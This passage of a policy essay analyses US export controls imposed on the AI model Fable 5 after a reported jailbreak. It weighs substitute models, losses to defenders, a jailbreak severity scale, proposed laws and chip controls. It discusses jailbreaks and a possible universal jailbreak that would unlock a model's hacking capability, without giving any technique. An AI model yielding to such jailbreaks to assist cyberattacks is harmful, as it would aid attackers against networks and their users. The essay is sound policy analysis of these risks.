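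So a gap ten times as wide makes the control a hundred times as valuable, because a wider gap also takes longer to close. If officials lifted the control after 18 days, it would have prevented about 68 of the 300 attacks.

The calculation treats all attackers alike, which overstates the control's benefit. The control mostly keeps out people who can't or won't open a false account, and they probably do less damage than a state hacking group that can. If the 60% kept out were responsible for only a tenth of the harm, the 12 points would shrink to 2.

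Repeated attempts also help attackers make up for a weak substitute. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, four attempts give a 34% chance, slightly better than one attempt with the restricted model. Four attempts with a cheap model may also cost less than a single attempt with an expensive model. But some tasks are beyond a weak model however often it tries, and on a defended network each failure may set off an alarm.

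For Fable 5, the relevant success rate is the one attackers can achieve despite the safeguards. Amazon's technique gave attackers almost no capability they couldn't get elsewhere. A universal jailbreak could have put them in the right-hand column.

Officials who take that possibility seriously can still use the incremental-risk approach. If they think there is a 10% chance that an attacker will have a universal jailbreak while the control is in force, they can multiply the 12 points by 10% and expect a fall of 1.2 points. The British AISI team's early progress towards a universal jailbreak was a reason to set that chance higher than they would from Amazon's report alone.

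### What do defenders lose?

Defenders obey the law, so a control shuts out nearly all the defenders it covers. If every defender loses access, their average success falls by 2 points with the close substitute and by 20 points with the weak one. Attackers' average success falls less, by 1.2 and 12 points.

This is a fair argument against a broad control, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that other models were nearly as good for attackers. Cody and the open letter's signatories made both arguments. If GPT-5.5 was a close substitute, defenders who switched to it lost little beyond the disruption of switching.

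Defenders may value small improvements more than attackers do, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender wants to find them all. This only partly resolves the contradiction in claiming that the June control was both ineffective against attackers and a serious loss of capability for defenders. Critics can plausibly call the control ineffective and disruptive, which is much easier to show.

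The calculation also shows the value of exemptions. Suppose officials approve a list that lets 80% of defenders keep using a model that has only a weak substitute. Defenders' average loss drops from 20 points to 4, while attackers still lose 12 if none of them gets onto the list. Lutnick's permission of 26 June did something like this for Mythos 5. The calculation doesn't show whether society is better off, because that depends on how many attackers and defenders there are and how much each success matters.

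### What if the jailbreak is shared but the capability isn't?

Rival models may share the jailbreak, the capability, both or neither, and the four combinations have different implications for policy.

| | Rivals can do the dangerous task | Rivals can't do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The jailbreak works on rivals** | A control on one model achieves little, and every provider needs to respond | A control on one model can deny attackers a lot |
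| **The jailbreak fails on rivals** | It depends on whether attackers can get the same help from a rival another way | A control on one model can deny attackers a lot |

If rival models can do the same task but the jailbreak fails on them, the value of a control depends on their safeguards. Suppose two American models can both break into a company's network, and a new jailbreak works on only one. Restricting that model until its developer fixes the safeguard denies attackers this capability, unless they have a different jailbreak for the second model or can download a third model that does the job without one.

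Amazon's finding doesn't quite fit any of these cases, because other models apparently found the same flaws without a jailbreak. In practice, it belongs with the cases where a control on one model achieves little.

If a jailbreak works on every capable model, it is a poor reason to control only one of them, but it may be a good reason to require every provider to fix the weakness. The critics argued that the government should lift the control because other models share the weakness. Someone who thought the weakness dangerous could use the same evidence to argue for a wider rule. Anthropic itself asked for regulation that applies equally to all developers of leading models.

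Others would put more responsibility on providers without using export controls. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should drop export controls that miss their aims, and that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Such rules could also cover American criminals, whom export controls don't affect. Just Security similarly says that export controls on open models do little to address misuse within the United States.

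American rules would still leave gaps, because the United States can't make Moonshot, a Chinese company, fix Kimi. In June, a rule covering every American provider could have affected the hardest hacking tasks, because the closest substitute for Mythos was GPT-5.5, another American model. It would have done little about simple flaws, which Chinese models could already find.

### Stopping access while officials check

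Comparing a model with its substitutes takes time, and officials may fear that an attack will come before they finish. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case for acting first persuasive. As Loveless describes it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the case is that a fast and sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because officials can "adjudicate the technical merits later".

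This argument works best when the suspension is short and the possible harm is large and permanent. It gets weaker with each day officials could have used to check the report. Running Amazon's requests on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would probably have taken a few days at most. If officials did this, they learned early that the technique itself gave attackers little. Fable 5 still stayed offline until Anthropic had a new classifier and had agreed to a list of commitments, which suggests that checking the report was not the control's only purpose.

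A suspension can also give defenders time to repair software. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but argues that restrictions help only in the very short term. Citing AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the leading ones, it predicted an open equivalent of Mythos within a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived sooner than that.

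The time a control gains is valuable only if defenders use it to fix flaws. According to Cody, Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the shutdown, and the Stimson Center warns that the people who repair software often can't keep up with existing reports. The administration also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps organizations defend themselves. That cut is hard to reconcile with a policy of gaining time for defense.

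The Stimson Center worries that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairs. It gives no evidence that this has happened, and a government could do both.

### Can officials use a control to put pressure on a company?

Officials have said fairly openly that the June control was also meant to change Anthropic's behaviour. David Sacks described the aim as getting the jailbreak fixed, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns, as quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

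In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said he considered export controls an appropriate way to deal with AI companies that don't cooperate (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model, and presented this as proof that the administration would "act with urgency".

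This kind of leverage works by making the company lose money and customers, so it could succeed even if every rival model were just as good at hacking. The June control succeeded by this standard.

Michael cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent, but they are not an encouraging one. Officials used export licences to make companies develop key recovery, but dropped that condition two years later, and the companies then stopped cooperating.

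Using export controls to discipline companies also raises a legal problem. The regulation Lutnick cited lets BIS act against an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, and a company's refusal to cooperate doesn't by itself create that risk. If officials say publicly that they use the controls for discipline, they may give the next company some useful evidence if it sues.

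Cody makes the charge of arbitrariness most directly, calling it hypocrisy that the order shut down Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 untouched, and saying the order gave OpenAI an advantage. Cody also connects the order to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which former CIA director Michael Hayden and several retired officers called "a category error".

Leaving GPT-5.5 alone was arbitrary if officials feared Amazon's technique, but not if they feared a broader failure of Fable 5's safeguards, because the model underneath Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.5 at long attacks. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which is some evidence that they weren't singling out Anthropic. But they have never published the assessment that would settle the question.

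Secrecy makes leverage more damaging because a company can't comply with a standard it hasn't seen, and "cooperate" could mean fixing a jailbreak or giving way in an unrelated contract dispute. The Stimson Center argues that if officials can use safety measures to discipline companies, the public should also judge those measures by their effect on democratic accountability. Foreign customers could also lose a service because of a dispute that has nothing to do with them.

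### Would a severity scale or a law work better?

Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests leading models before release, including with their safeguards removed. But there is no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Without one, each decision sets a precedent, and the precedents gradually become a rule that nobody has debated.

Anthropic's draft severity scale, which grades a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, could supply part of that standard. Scoring capability gain applies the incremental-risk approach to a single jailbreak, so the score falls as other models catch up. If officials tied a control to the score, they would have a reason to lift the control once attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability would have scored much higher in June than in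 December, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The scale has weaknesses as a guide for governments. A technique that needs specialist knowledge scores low on discoverability, which makes sense for ordinary criminals but not for a foreign intelligence service that already has that knowledge. Companies also wrote the draft for their own use. Anthropic says it will start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in active use against a power grid, but the scale doesn't cover when a government should intervene.

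Only a law could settle with authority when a control on one model is still worth imposing. Loveless lists what it would have to specify: how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall, who decides, on what evidence, and what chance the company has to respond. Loveless says export law settled these questions long ago for chips and encryption but has barely begun to settle them for AI models.

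Bills in Congress mostly deal with what BIS may control. They include the Remote Access Security Act and the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act; the latter would let BIS control exports of certain AI systems. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expected both bills to hinder foreign adversaries but also to limit AI development in the United States. Giving BIS clearer powers would resolve much of the legal dispute over the June letter. But the remote access bill's test, which the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes as "serious risk", is too vague for a developer to know which jailbreak would trigger a control.

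A review before release would avoid some of the disruption of a recall. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare the system Amodei proposed to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and point out that China already requires a review. Developers there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a model to the public. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, so a country can require reviews and still have a fast-moving AI industry. However, China's process also enforces censorship, and the number of registrations doesn't measure how well it detects hacking risks.

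A review can't catch every jailbreak, so a law would still need an emergency power. The law could let officials act the same day, as Lutnick did, but require them to give the company their evidence within a fixed time and end the control after a few weeks unless they can justify it. The limit on the control's length would have changed little in June, since the control ended after 18 days anyway, but it would matter more in a dispute that neither side wanted to settle.

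### Are controls on chips a better alternative?

Chip controls can delay the substitutes that would make a control on an American model pointless, though they don't take any existing model away from attackers.

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because only a few companies make them and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

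Leaks can also do less damage to chip controls than to controls on model access. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a think tank that favours tough policies towards China, argues that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, while training needs a large and steady supply of matching hardware for weeks. A few hundred smuggled chips won't train a leading model, whereas an intelligence service may get everything it wants from an existing model through the same number of false accounts.

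Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November targets this practice. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 Nvidia H200s at about 16,000 units each.

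The limit applies to linked data centres combined, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work across several. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports.

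Early signs suggest that the rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. People familiar with the companies' plans told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. According to the same report, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

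If a delay like Moonshot's made the weak substitute in the example improve half as fast, the gap would take ten months to close instead of five. A control on the restricted model would then prevent about 600 successful attacks instead of 300. The two kinds of control can therefore reinforce each other.

These are forecasts from unnamed people, and anyone who wants the United States to relax the rule has a reason to exaggerate its effects. Chinese developers may also adapt. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

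Sources disagree about whether earlier chip controls worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser call their record "a cautionary tale", because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening. FDD replies that computing power is now the main limit on Chinese developers, and that DeepSeek trained its best-known models on chips it bought before the controls or rented abroad. Both could be right if the gap would have narrowed faster without the controls, but neither source measures this.

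It is clearer that BIS has often misjudged the details. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that BIS's first rules were written with too low an estimate of how much developers could do by combining large numbers of weaker chips. The government has also worked against its own policy by allowing some sales of the H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales will help Chinese companies develop better models.

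Chip controls take months to affect which models people can use, so they would not have helped an official who believed on 12 June that Fable 5 was an immediate danger. They also do not remove models that have already been published. A copy of GLM-5.2 needs about five H200s, so a data centre could run about 150 copies for Chinese customers without reaching the new rule's threshold.
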